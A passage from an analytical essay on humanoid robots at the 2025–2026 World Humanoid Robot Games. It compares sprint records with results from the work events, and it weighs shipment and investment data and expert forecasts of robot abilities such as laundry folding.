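The weighting also complicates the 2025 sprint result. The organisers multiplied an autonomous runner's time by 0.8, according to their rule book, 世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025). The winner, Tiangong, ran 21.50 seconds, which counted as 17.20 because it was the only fully autonomous runner, according to *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games* (Wang, 2025). Unitree's H1 robots had run the distance in nearly 20 seconds in the semi-finals, according to *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*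 (Yu, 2025). The sprint time therefore fell by a factor of about 2.3 compared with the fastest humanoid of 2025. The factor of 2.5 applies to autonomous robots, since every sprinter in 2026 had to run autonomously.

### How far the human records are comparable

The robots beat the men's world records in all four races, but they were built to do very little else. Scott Walter, who researches robotics for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that the designers had removed joints from the shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles. They also left off the wrists and hands and moved weight closer to the body. Moving a kilogram from the ankle to the knee, about half as far from the hip, makes it roughly four times easier to swing. Walter called the winners "barely humanoid" and pointed out that they couldn't run in the relay because they had no hands to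 hold the baton.

The robots also didn't have to stop themselves. Several, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after finishing the 100-metre final. Staff sprayed some with fire extinguishers, and nearly all the runners left on stretchers, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

The crashes look worse than they are, because the organisers put the mat only a few metres beyond the line. At the winner's average speed of 11.6 metres per second, a robot needs at least 6.8 metres to stop, even with good grip (a friction coefficient of 1). A human sprinter would have hit the mat too. But Walter says the robots couldn't have stopped without crashing anyway. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* (2026) describes controlled deceleration as a core part of useful high-speed movement near people.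 It also notes that reports of the first record run omitted the robot's exact configuration, the timing method and the start procedure.

Comparisons with the human high-jump record of 2.45 metres are even less meaningful. Human high jumpers take a run-up, while the robots jumped from a standing start. The 2025 rules measured the height from the floor to the lowest part of the robot's body, so a robot could increase its measured height by pulling up its legs.

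The year-to-year improvement in 100-metre times is still real, because the distance doesn't change, but some of it came from removing parts that a working robot would need.

### What the robots had to do in the work events

In the restaurant event, a robot picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the timer. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the timer had to be set to five minutes, and that robots lost points if they were off by more than one minute or spilled too much of a drink. In the industrial assembly event, robots copied the steps of a production line for engine cylinder heads. In another event, robots had 30 minutes to charge three electric cars in turn, or to unplug the chargers and put them back.

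The cable event tested vision, alignment and controlled force. A cable bends as the robot pushes it, which can tilt the plug away from the socket, so the robot has to detect and correct the angle. CP24 and Xinhua described the event before the Games ended, and neither gave results.

The household event was the longest test of continuous work. Robots could earn 75 points for tidying a living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry, according to Global Times. Partway through, a voice told the robot to fetch a parcel and then resume its task. If a person stepped in, the organisers classed the whole run as remote-controlled and halved the score.

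That rule strongly rewards autonomy. Suppose a robot tidies and folds perfectly by itself, earning 175 points, then gets stuck at the washing machine. If its team stops there, it keeps the 175. If someone steers it through the laundry, it earns all 300 points but keeps only 150. The team scores higher by leaving the laundry undone, though a household would prefer clean clothes. A high score is good evidence of autonomy but doesn't measure how much work the robot finished.

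### Why 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare

The rule book for the first Games set six work tasks: carrying crates to a rack, sorting engine valves, fetching medicines, pushing pills out of their packaging, delivering suitcases and clearing rubbish from a hotel room. Suitcase delivery came closest to being repeated in the second year, but the organisers made it much harder.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
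| Place | Indoor arena with doors printed on stickers | Working hotel with narrow corridors |
| Luggage | Up to five empty 20-inch suitcases | Suitcases of different sizes |
| Other tasks in the same run | None | Restock the room, clear the linen, make the bed |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Weighting | Autonomous score × 1.5 | Remotely controlled score × 0.5 |

Even a complete set of times from both years wouldn't show the rate of improvement, because a robot that took 15 minutes in each year would have done very different amounts of work. Race times can be compared because the distance stayed the same and only the robots changed.

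The time limits give a rough idea of what the organisers thought possible. In the 2025 crate final, robots had 15 minutes to move two 5-kilogram crates to a rack, or seven and a half minutes per crate. In the pill final, they had 20 minutes to push out 22 capsules, or nearly a minute each. A person could do either task in a small fraction of the time. By 2026 the organisers expected robots to do several chores in 20 to 30 minutes. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that the work events were significantly harder than the year before.

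So robots have almost certainly got better at these kinds of jobs. But an organiser can raise the difficulty for other reasons, such as to put on a better show, and a time limit doesn't show how many robots met it.

### What the robots achieved

The clearest work result came from a contest for robot hands. LinkerBot, a Beijing company, won the power-tool event by driving 18 screws in five minutes without human intervention, according to People's Daily. That is about 17 seconds per screw, while a person with a powered screwdriver would probably need a few seconds. People's Daily did not report how many screws the robot dropped or drove in crooked. The event was not held the year before, so there is no result from that year to compare.

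Galbot's robots won the home, restaurant and retail events, competing fully autonomously in all three. One household run took more than 20 minutes. This is stronger evidence than most videos provide, because judges watched the run and an interruption would have lowered the score. The robot may have done less than 20 minutes' worth of human work, since a slow robot takes longer over the same chore. Understanding AI observes that today's most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most. The household run may well fit that description.

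The firefighting event was much less successful. Robots had 30 minutes at a real fire station to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves, and find and put out a fire. Only three of the 12 teams that ran on 16 August finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Some operators had virtual-reality headsets and several robots had wheels, so the event required neither full autonomy nor walking. It rained, and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise things.

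A robot from the company UniX AI was among those that finished in time, though it moved more slowly than a firefighter would. Its hand needed two tries to line up with the target. The team had programmed it to look for white smoke after first using the extinguisher and to try again only if it saw none, a kind of check that a dancing robot doesn't have to make.

Three teams finished, but that doesn't give a success rate for any one robot. Each run shows how one team's robot performed that morning, and a team that failed might have finished the next day. The event does allow a comparison with the races. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) places the Tiangong team at the same Beijing centre that built the record-breaking sprinter, and that team completed one of the three firefighting tasks.

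The organisers also released more than 2,500 hours of data from training, preparation and the competitions. If the data include failed attempts, researchers could calculate each task's success rate. Liu Weiliang, a Beijing official, told Xinhua that performance at the Games "itself provides evidence of commercial viability". That claim would be reasonable if the organisers published speeds, failure counts and costs for each job, because a medal shows only that one robot did better than its rivals.

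### A warehouse and a company's claim

For Galbot's warehouse robot, we have something closer to a rate. If Galbot's newer installations really are twice as fast, that nearly matches the sprinters' improvement and is the best evidence for the viewer's inference.

The original figure of 40 seconds per box comes from an outsider who visited one warehouse, while the 20-second figure comes from the company. The newer warehouses might also have easier boxes or shorter distances between shelf and chute. A fair comparison would test the old and new software in the same warehouse.

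If a robot doubles its speed but still fails on the same share of boxes, it fails twice as often per hour. A worker then spends twice as long each hour fixing each robot's failures, so one worker can look after only half as many robots. Halving the failure rate per box as well would keep the worker's load the same.

The need to retrain a robot for every new product also limits the benefit of speed. Understanding AI argues that employers have already used conventional machines to automate most of the single tasks that justify so much effort. A humanoid would stand out if it could take on new products and places with little extra training. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, called this adaptability the industry's biggest bottleneck, according to Daily News' *China Focus Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), a fuller version of the Xinhua report. He said that success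 rates can approach 100 per cent in controlled settings, but may fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University and a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told AP that progress will be measured in warehouses and factories "where humanoids do work autonomously for hours". To judge a claim about such work, an outsider would need to know how many items the robot handled, how many hours it ran, how often people stepped in, and what the job cost before and after. The number of robots a company has installed does not provide any of this information.

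### Who buys the robots

Sales may not settle whether humanoids can do useful work, although companies don't usually pay for useless machines. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97 per cent of the world total, according to an industry report summarised in Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026).

These figures show that factories can make humanoids in quantity, but not that the humanoids do useful work. A university buys a robot to experiment on it, and a rental firm like the one in Changsha buys robots to put on shows. Neither needs the robot to stack shelves. Better athletic performance may well increase such sales, because customers at a shopping centre will pay to see a flip.

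The shipment total also depends on which robots count as humanoids. High Torque Robotics sells one that is 80 centimetres tall, weighs about 13 kilograms and costs 39,800 yuan (about $5,900), and it competed in the sprints, the high jump and the martial arts. If the total includes machines like this, it may reflect demand from hobbyists more than from employers.

Even commercial use can be ambiguous evidence of a robot's usefulness. At a market outside the Games, robots served as vendors at 28 of the 70 stalls, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), but visitors to a robot festival would probably queue at a stall because a robot was running it. Repeat orders would be better evidence. An employer that tries ten robots on a production line and then buys a hundred more for the same job has probably found them worth the money, whereas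 a first order may only be for a trial.

### Do athletics and work improve together?

Robots' athletic and work performance seem to be loosely linked, with work performance improving more slowly. Both benefit from stronger joints, better batteries and better control of heat. A robot that can run for 50 minutes without overheating is better suited to a long shift than one that stops after 50 metres, as Inami's G1 did before its modifications.

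The link is also stronger in sports that involve an object. Galbot's robot played tennis against the former professional Zheng Jie at the opening ceremony, and the company says the robot made its own decisions. Besides keeping its balance, it had to track the ball, reach it and hit it back, and after a fall it got up and carried on. Tennis is still easier than most housework in one respect, because a ball's flight is quite predictable and every ball is nearly the same. Galbot also won three work events, so one company can do well in both areas.

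The record-breaking sprinters are different, because their makers improved them by taking things away. X-Humanoid entered another robot, TianYi 2.0, in all the work events. It has wheels and a torso that moves up and down between 130 and 165 centimetres, a sensible design for reaching both a towel rail and the bottom of a bedside cabinet. The drop in sprint time from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds therefore didn't make the company's working robot any quicker at changing a bed.

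Nor do stronger legs improve a robot's grip or supply the hours of recordings that Physical Intelligence needed for each chore.

None of this proves that robots are improving slowly at work. At the 2026 Games they did chores that the organisers hadn't attempted in 2025, and a task can go from impossible to routine suddenly once somebody collects the right data. But the evidence doesn't include a rate of improvement for work to compare with the sprinters' 2.5.

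The organisers could cheaply produce a record of work results that can be compared across years by keeping a few jobs unchanged. The 2025 crate event would suit this because the rule book already fixes the size and weight of the crates, the height of the shelves and the layout of the room. Each team would get several attempts, and the organisers would publish every time and every failure. They should also publish the median team's result, which would be more useful to an employer than the winner's time because the employer will probably buy an ordinary robot with ordinary support.

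## How viewers, investors and forecasters have read the demonstrations

People see far more of robots' flips and sprints than of their attempts at chores such as making a bed. No published survey appears to have asked viewers of either Gala what they thought the robots could do and compared the answers with tests of the robots, so it is unclear how many viewers overestimate the robots and how many underestimate them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from what viewers wrote, what investors and customers did with their money, and what forecasters predicted.

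### The audience

CGTN, a channel of the state broadcaster, claimed 23 billion views for the broadcaster's own 2026 Gala. According to Ngo, CGTN also claimed the largest live audience in 13 years and a 37.3 per cent rise in views on the previous year, which would put the 2025 total at about 16.8 billion. The world has about 8 billion people, so the 23 billion must count many viewers several times.

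Some comments suggest that viewers enjoyed the robots without overestimating what they could do. Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Robots Can Now Run Up Walls*, describes social-media users comparing the kung fu with the awkward handkerchief dance of a year earlier and seeing an enormous leap. One Reddit user called the routine "cool" but asked, "Can I please get one that just cleans my house and does the laundry?" That person had clearly noticed that the show didn't demonstrate housework. But a journalist picked the comment, perhaps because it was funny, so it can't tell us what most viewers thought.

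Understanding AI reports that demonstrations like these have created a lot of anxiety about job losses among casual observers, while the robotics experts its writer interviewed took a more nuanced view. This is the closest thing to a direct statement that the public overrates the robots, but it rests on one writer's impression rather than a poll.

Users of the Chinese platform Weibo had mixed reactions to the fall of Unitree's H2-X in October 2026 (Mint, 2026). Some thought Unitree should keep such errors to a minimum even in a robot it wasn't yet mass-producing, while others considered them natural in a developing technology. One wrote that the accident was no reason to reject robotics altogether, and others discussed the stiffness of the robot's structure and the strength of its materials. These users reasonably treated the fall as evidence about the machine, though those who commented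 on its structure probably know more about engineering than the average viewer.

Guests could reasonably have been misled when Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a live event in October 2024. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and "not walled off". Both statements were true, but guests could not have learned from them that, according to press reports, people were operating the robots.

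Researchers could measure misreading directly by randomly assigning viewers to watch a clip of either the kung fu or the same robot walking. Both groups would estimate the robot's chances of picking up a can, opening a door and folding a towel, and the robot would then try those tasks. The difference between the groups' estimates would show how much the kung fu clip changes expectations, and comparing the estimates with the results would show whether viewers expect too much or too little.

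The study wouldn't need to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. If answers typically vary by 25 percentage points around the average, a difference of 7.5 points is 0.3 standard deviations, and each group needs about 175 people. A poll about jobs would be more useful if it asked for a date as well. Someone who expects robots to take over warehouse work in two years and someone who expects it in thirty might both say that they are worried.

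### Where the money went

People who spend money on robots have a stronger reason than commentators to judge correctly what the robots can do. But it is hard to show that a televised demonstration caused any particular investment, because much of the funding was already in place.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | China has 451,700 registered "smart robotics" companies |
| January 2025 | Unitree's robots dance with handkerchiefs at the Gala |
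| September 2025 | Investors value the American humanoid maker Figure at $39 billion |
| Whole of 2025 | Makers deliver about 13,000 humanoids worldwide |
| February 2026 | Unitree's robots perform kung fu at the Gala |
| First half of 2026 | Chinese makers ship more than 40,000 humanoids |

The first row comes from state data quoted by The Irish Times. According to the same data, the companies have total capital of 6.44 trillion yuan (about €790 billion), an average of about 14 million yuan each. A category with nearly half a million companies must include far more than makers of humanoids. The companies had registered before the first of the two Gala performances, so neither performance can have prompted them. Robots may have appeared on national television partly because the government had already made robotics a priority. Georg Stieler, the consultant who doubted that the dances showed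 much about reliability, pointed out how directly the Gala connects industrial policy to "prime-time spectacle".

Shipments rose steeply after the second Gala. Chinese makers shipped about three times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as the whole world did in 2025, according to figures Ngo cites from the research firm Omdia. The bank Barclays estimated that about 15,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, more than Omdia's total for deliveries, so the two must define either the robots or the year differently. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

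Factories had to order motors and hire workers well before they could ship robots in those numbers, and Unitree has also cut its prices, so the kung fu may not explain the shipments. Separating the show's effect would require the dates of the orders and the names of the buyers. The Gala probably changed little if orders had been climbing at the same rate since the previous autumn. The case for an effect would be much stronger if orders jumped in late February, and only for the models that appeared on stage.

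Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that buyers had misread the show, since rental firms want robots that can perform.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. China's mainland exchanges close for the Lunar New Year, so traders can't respond until the holiday ends, and by then other news has built up. In January 2025 the Gala also came a day after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had upset technology shares around the world. A rise in robotics shares when trading resumed could have reflected excitement about the robots' handkerchief dance, Chinese AI, or both.

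Economists usually handle this by estimating how a share normally moves with the market and looking at what is left over:

unexplained return = r − (α + β × m)

The part of a share's return that the market does not explain is r − (α + βm), where r is the share's return, m is the market's, and α and β come from the share's past behaviour. Suppose a company that makes robot joints rises 9 per cent on the first trading day after the Gala, while technology shares in general rise 6 per cent. If the company's β is 1.2 and its α is close to zero, the market explains 7.2 points of the rise and leaves 1.8, far less than the 9 per cent a headline would report. If the share often moves 3 per cent in a day for no obvious reason, those 1.8 points are no evidence that the Gala had any effect.

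Figure's valuation is better evidence of what investors think they are buying. They agreed to it between the two Galas, and Figure is an American company that trains its robots largely on videos of people doing tasks. Investors were betting on manipulation, which makes sense if Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, is right. He told Understanding AI that manipulation is the unsolved problem that "unlocks 90% plus of the value" in robotics. On that estimate, the abilities a flip demonstrates account for at most a tenth of that value.

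### Warnings of a bubble

Rodney Brooks thinks investors like Figure's are wasting their money, because he doubts that robots can learn dexterity from videos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt Roomba maker iRobot says Elon Musk's…*, quotes his prediction that a lot of money "will have disappeared" into squeezing performance out of today's humanoids. Brooks suggested that the big technology companies and venture capitalists would get closer to their goals by giving a fifth as much to university researchers.

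Chinese regulators have a different worry. Tangermann mentions that they had warned of an impending bubble as new robotics companies rushed in and risked crowding one another out. A crowded market can ruin investors even if the robots work well, because too many companies sell similar machines to the same customers. So neither a boom nor a wave of bankruptcies would show whether humanoids are useful.

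Brooks co-founded iRobot and later left. Its Roomba vacuum cleaners have done a real household job for years without looking anything like a person. Even so, the company's value fell from about $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million in late 2025, when it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to let its main Chinese manufacturer take it over.

### Running and laundry in the expert surveys

Forecasts are easier to check than comments or investments if they include a date. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI since 2016. The survey includes questions on when a two-legged robot will beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets, and when a machine will fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee.

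The first survey ran in May and June 2016, about eighteen months before Atlas's backflip. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21 per cent) replied. Each milestone went to a random subset of them. The 30 asked about laundry gave it an even chance within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022, and the 28 asked about the race gave it the same chance within 11.8 years, or by about the spring of 2028.

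Half the respondents behind these dates named the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half gave the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the point where the average reached 50 per cent. If one person thinks laundry is 80 per cent likely by 2022 and another thinks it is 20 per cent likely, the combined date is 2022, although neither would have chosen that year as their own 50 per cent date. People given fixed years tended to make later forecasts than people given fixed probabilities, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

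Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked other researchers the laundry question in a separate 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but only 19 answered. The median estimate for an even chance that machines could do it was ten years, or 2029, though answers ranged from already possible to 15 years. The median estimate for a 90 per cent chance was also 15 years, or 2034.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it had almost four times as many respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both surveys. The table compares the forecasts for the two robot tasks with those for the surveys' most general question, which asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. A dash means the published text gives no date.

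| When researchers answered | Even chance for laundry | Even chance for the race | Even chance for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Early 2022 | Spring 2028 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | – | – | 2060 |
| October 2023 | By 2033 | By 2033 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | – | – | 2042 |

The 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. These included laundry and the race, and the chart of the results lists laundry ahead of the race. The last row comes from the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, focuses on the general forecast and the risk of catastrophe rather than on individual tasks. It also reports that 1,580 answers remained after screening, that only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and that employees of the leading AI companies are probably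 underrepresented.

Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, the forecast for the race moved about 3.5 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the forecast for laundry about 0.7 years earlier. We would expect this pattern if researchers had watched robots do parkour and updated only their forecasts for running, which would be the right way to read such videos. However, the confidence intervals are wide (0.3 to 6.8 years for the race and −3.4 to 4.7 for laundry), and the difference between the two shifts is only about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily account for it.

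### How the two forecasts turned out

A humanoid would almost certainly beat the world's best runners over 5 kilometres, though nobody has yet staged such a race. The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged 2 minutes 23 seconds per kilometre. At that pace, it would finish 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest men take more than 12 and a half.

The later surveys define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A robot reached the necessary speed in April 2026, so the race must have been feasible by about April 2025, roughly nine years after the first survey and three years before the date it produced. The 28 respondents were a little too pessimistic, but not badly wrong for such a long-range forecast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives dates of 2021.5 for laundry and 2026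 for the race, probably because it summarises the answers differently. On those figures, the race forecast was even closer.

The laundry forecast, by contrast, was too optimistic. Physical Intelligence's robot folded an inside-out T-shirt in late 2025, but it was still slow and unreliable at such chores. No company appears to have shown a robot folding mixed clothes at the speed of a shop worker. Since several companies have been trying hard, the task probably wasn't feasible even in late 2025, so the forecast was off by nearly four years and possibly much more.

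The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold laundry about six years before winning the race, but the race came first. They made this mistake despite knowing far more about machine learning than the average viewer, and they had not been misled by backflip videos. They seem to have assumed that folding a shirt is easier than outrunning a champion, as it is for people. Physical tasks may have been outside most respondents' field, and few would have compared these two directly, since each person considered only a few milestones. But respondents in 2023 still put laundry ahead of the race, even though they had seen years of acrobatic videos and about 250 people estimated each task.

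Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when a machine could do a task much closer to useful labour. The task was to install the electrical wiring in a new home, given only a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would get. It was one of the six tasks respondents placed more than ten years away. Machine-learning researchers therefore didn't expect robots to take over skilled manual work soon, though they were too optimistic about laundry.

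### Musk, Wang and Brooks

The next table lists dated forecasts by some people with a large stake in the subject, and two other forecasts that we can compare with what has happened.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, by September 2025 | Tesla will start selling Optimus in 2026 | Falls due at the end of December |
| Rodney Brooks, September 2025 | No profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years | Open until after 2035 |
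| Brooks, September 2025 | Successful "humanoids" in 15 years will have wheels and multiple arms | Open until 2040 |
| Musk, January 2026 | The main competition in humanoids will come from China | Right so far |
| Morgan Stanley, by February 2026 | China's humanoid sales will reach 28,000 in 2026 | Probably far too low |
| Reyk Knuhtsen, after the 2026 Gala | Robots will eventually perform at superhuman level | Already true of running |
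| Wang Xingxing, October 2026 | A "ChatGPT moment" for robots as early as 2027 | Open |

Musk's sales forecast could come true even if Optimus isn't useful, because a company can sell a robot that doesn't work very well. What Optimus does now is also in dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Tesla's claim that it already performs tasks autonomously in the company's factories, while Tangermann writes that the robots still rely heavily on remote operators. Both accounts may be right, if the robots do a few simple jobs by themselves and need a person for the rest. Tesla could settle the question by publishing how many hours the robots work each week and how often a person takes over.

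His forecast about competition has held up better. Chinese makers now ship nearly all of the world's humanoids, but the prediction was fairly safe because they already shipped most of them in 2025.

On the day the H2-X lost its lower leg, Unitree's founder, Wang, said in Hangzhou that robots could have their "ChatGPT moment" as early as next year. The phrase refers to the chatbot that made AI familiar to the general public within weeks of its release in late 2022. Wang also said that a breakthrough in physical AI would most likely come "within the next one to two years, or two to three years". Together, his forecasts run from 2027 to late 2029. Mint describes the expected change as advances in robots' ability to understand and carry out real-world tasks, which is too vague to check. A checkable version might be that a robot on sale to the public can enter a home it has never seen and complete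 most of ten ordinary chores on spoken request. Wang has an obvious interest in being optimistic, since customers and investors are more likely to buy now if they expect a breakthrough soon.

Brooks's forecasts conflict with Wang's less than they seem to. A robot that lost money could still count as Wang's moment if it amazed the public by tidying unfamiliar kitchens. It wouldn't contradict Brooks's first forecast, which is about profit. Brooks and Wang would clearly disagree about whether a humanoid could do profitable work with its hands by 2030. It is too early for Brooks to be proved wrong on that point, and Physical Intelligence's results on Holson's chores are mixed evidence.

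His 15-year forecast will be hard to score because he also expects people to keep using the word "humanoid" for machines that look nothing like humans. If a wheeled robot with three arms is a commercial success in 2040, he can say he predicted it, and Musk can say humanoids succeeded. The trend towards wheels is already partly visible in working robots such as X-Humanoid's TianYi 2.0.

Understanding AI is also cautious and expects it to take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome all the obstacles to useful robots. That range is wide enough to fit almost any outcome short of a sudden breakthrough.

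### Errors in both directions

Sceptics have made mistakes too. In April 2025, robots at Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon stumbled, crashed and broke down. According to Ngo, performances around that time, including the wobbly handkerchief dance, fuelled doubts about the technology. Within a year, the next winner beat the human record, so anyone who had concluded that athletic humanoids were far off was wrong. By the surveys' definition of feasible, the best laboratories could already have achieved that performance at the time of the 2025 race.

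Viewers who dismiss humanoid robots after a public fall read too much into a demonstration, as enthusiasts do with flips. A fall is weak evidence of what a laboratory could achieve in twelve months with stronger joints and more training.

Morgan Stanley's forecast was also too cautious, if the shipment figures are comparable. The bank projected that China's humanoid sales would more than double to 28,000 in 2026, but Chinese makers had shipped over 40,000 by the end of June. Exports, or the small, cheap robots that some counts include, may explain part of the gap. But a forecaster who thought the shows were pure propaganda would have missed the growth of a real industry, even if many of its customers wanted robots for research or entertainment.

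The dated forecasts that proved wrong suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon robots would run well and how many robots companies would sell, and to overestimate how soon robots would handle clothes. After the 2026 Gala, Stieler similarly said that progress in dexterity was "not as fast as in locomotion".

But these few cases can't show which error is more common. People who worry that a dancing robot will take their job seldom name a year, so the worry can't be checked later, whereas survey respondents and banks give numbers. Press coverage adds its own bias. Knuhtsen and Omdia's Lian Jye Su, the two enthusiastic analysts in Ngo's report, both named abilities that robots still lacked, and neither claimed that the robots were ready for work. Viewers may often make that claim outright and analysts rarely, because analysts expect journalists to call them again.
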